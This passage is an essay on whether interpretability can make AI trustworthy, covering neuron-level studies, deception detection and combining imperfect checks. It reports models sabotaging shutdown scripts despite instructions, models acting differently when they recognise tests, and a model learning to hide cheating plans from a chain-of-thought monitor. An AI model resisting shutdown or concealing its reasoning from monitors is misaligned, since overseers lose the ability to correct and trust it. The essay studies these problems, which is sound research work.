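Rudin also opposes adding explanations to opaque models after training. If an explanation matched the model in every case, the court could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the model's output for one defendant in ten, and nobody can tell from the explanation which ones. Rudin therefore proposes that nobody use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable one performs as well.

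Rudin's advice is hard to argue with when a readable model is just as accurate. Readable models matched the best opaque ones on the pneumonia data, and Cinà and colleagues cite another that did so in predicting strokes. It is less clear how often such a model exists. Cinà and colleagues point out that a single pixel, unlike a blood glucose entry, means nothing by itself. When a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor still doesn't know whether the model recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. Language models, the systems that worry safety researchers most, have no readable substitute, so following Rudin's advice would mean not using them.

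### Doubts among safety researchers

Neel Nanda leads the team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues that this research will not provide a dependable test for deception. Current methods leave part of a model's activity unexplained, where a deceptive plan might lie, and it is very hard to show that a tool has missed nothing. Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests will be reliable enough either, especially for models more capable than the people testing them, and therefore recommends that developers combine several imperfect checks, including interpretability.

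Nanda's team changed its own research accordingly. Earlier in 2025 it had tried to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests, but a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's activations with weights learned from labelled examples, had done better. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams produced different maps of the same model, and that the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at useful jobs such as lie detection. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team gave up on fully reverse-engineering models. It now picks practical problems, tries the simplest method first and judges each method by whether it helps.

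In one example of the pragmatic approach that bears directly on the drug comparison, researchers at Anthropic found internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, and suppressed them while testing the model. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Suppression is a crude way to hide a trial from the model, and it may have had other effects. But it addresses a weakness of behavioural testing that better prompts may not fix, and it doesn't require a full account of how Claude works.

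In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that more than a decade of work has produced little of practical value. They say this is to be expected, because large models are complex systems, like brains or the weather, and may have no description that is both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp. They think researchers should start with the model as a whole, look for broad patterns of activation that correspond to something like honesty, and learn to measure and adjust those patterns.

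This contradicts premise 6 less than the title suggests. A pattern of activations linked to honesty is still inside the model, and a researcher who adjusts it and observes the effect is collecting evidence about the mechanism. Hendrycks and Hiscott reject explanations built from individual neurons and connections. Their argument about length is also stronger against a complete account of a model than against an account of one behaviour, which may be short.

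### The shutdown inquiry

A 2025 case shows how much researchers can learn about a model without looking inside it. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had language models work through a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Some disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Many people took this as a sign that the models wanted to preserve themselves.

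Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated the behaviour in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They first read the chains of thought of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the model seemed to treat finishing the problems as its main job and the shutdown as an obstacle. To test this, they rewrote the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over the remaining problems. Gemini stopped resisting, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. When the researchers removed the conflict and only asked the models to shut themselves down, the models always complied.

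The rewritten instruction is diagnostic because a model with a strong preference for survival would probably have kept resisting. It isn't conclusive, since a weak preference might give way to a firm order. The request to shut down makes a weak preference less likely, because it gave models that preferred to survive a reason to resist, and there was no unfinished task to explain resistance. But the explanation may not apply to every model. In a later paper, Palisade reported that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown despite explicit instructions not to interfere, in some conditions up to 97% of the time.

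Rajamanoharan and Nanda nevertheless identified a likely cause by changing the input and observing the output. This exposes an ambiguity in premise 6. If "evidence about the mechanism" includes such experiments, the premise is much more plausible, but then people can get that evidence from an opaque model. If it means evidence from the model's internals, the shutdown inquiry is a counterexample. However, the inquiry started with a visible behaviour, and they would have had nothing to investigate if the model had concealed its resistance.

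### The claim that neurons are readable

One reason for pessimism about interpretability is that individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this impression was largely mistaken. Cammarata reports that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's response) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

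The most famous confusing neuron, in an image model from the 2010s, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as evidence of superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape shared by cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Other neurons seem to pick up related concepts during training. One that began by detecting the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final result might well think the combination was arbitrary.

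Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary. The percentages depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out on the blog thezvi that the rise from 1.7% to 90% also compares different models and different standards. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison on GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure, in which Cammarata, using modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons. That is still a very large increase, though the standard may have become looser too.

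Some readers at OpenAI called the essay a historic moment, but many interpretability researchers were less impressed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that he thought the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose.

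Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Someone may know what nearly every neuron responds to without knowing what the neurons do together. In the Hindustan Times article, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata accepts that how neurons combine is an open question, but expects each explained neuron to make its neighbours easier to explain.

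#### Groups of neurons at work

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports part of Cammarata's case. It found that individual neurons gave descriptions as compact as those made from sparse autoencoder features. If so, researchers may not need a second network to untangle the first.

Goodfire ran the best test so far of what neurons do together. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of neurons that repeatedly mattered for the same predictions. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million pieces of text, estimated which neurons most influenced each next word, and linked neurons that often appeared together. They then tested each group on new text by removing its neurons, and by keeping them while removing nearly all the others in the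 same layers.

One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". With the group in place, the model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential". Without it, the model wrote "crucial". To measure such changes over many texts, the researchers used the KL divergence between the original probabilities p and the new probabilities q:

KL divergence = Σ p × log(p / q)

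The sum runs over all possible next words, and zero means that nothing changed. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four neurons that are active for almost any text, out of the 86,016 in those six layers, gave 0.053. Removing any one of the six made hardly any difference, because the others could make up for it.

This is strong evidence about a small piece of grammar. Over the whole test set, groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution to the prediction in 10.3% of texts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They accounted for 12 or more layers in only 3.3% of texts. Most groups handled common phrases or made particular words less likely, and few carried out retrieval or calculation. The method also examines only the last position in the text, so it misses anything neurons do across several positions. Shilov and colleagues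 stress that the method may fail to find groups that exist, so 10.3% is not an upper limit. But a model is still largely opaque if most of its predictions lack an explanation, even when most of its neurons have labels.

### Necessary, sufficient or additional

An AI system doesn't always need to be interpretable to deserve trust. A hospital can have good evidence that an opaque heart disease model works on its own patients, just as doctors had good evidence that aspirin worked before they knew how. Interpretability is more plausibly necessary for a capable model that may recognise tests and could do great harm in situations nobody can safely stage. But the arguments for this show only that behavioural evidence is weak. They don't show that evidence from the model's internals is strong enough to replace it, and they don't rule out other safeguards, such as strict limits on what the model can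 do.

Interpretability isn't sufficient for trust, because a person can understand a model perfectly and discover that it is bad. Understanding a good model isn't enough either if it will be used in conditions nobody has examined. The asthma rule was completely readable, but it took medical knowledge to see what was wrong with it. Partial understanding can also make people overconfident, which Barez and colleagues list among the dangers of the field.

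The more modest claim is that a model's internals are a source of evidence partly independent of its behaviour. Nanda's case for combining checks depends on this. Suppose that one model in ten is deceptive, that behavioural tests miss 40% of deceptive models, that an internal check misses 60%, and that neither raises false alarms. If the misses are independent, both checks together miss 24%:

0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24

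A mediocre check can be worth having if it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose a model has a 10% probability of being deceptive before any checks. The probability falls to 4.3% if the model passes the tests, and to 2.6% if it also passes the internal check. But if the internal check catches only models that the tests would have caught anyway, the probability stays at 4.3%. If deceptive models recognise every test and always pass, the tests are worthless, but the same internal check, if it still works, lowers the probability from 10% to 6.3%.

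It is still uncertain how independent the two kinds of evidence are. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are suited to the failures that behavioural tests miss, and researchers mostly develop their tools on behaviour they can already see. Developers can also destroy that independence by training a model against the tool that monitors it. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat, and it learned to cheat without writing the plan down. A model trained until an internal monitor stopped raising alarms might likewise learn to plan in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Developers who want a second source of evidence therefore need to keep at least one of their interpretability tools out of training.
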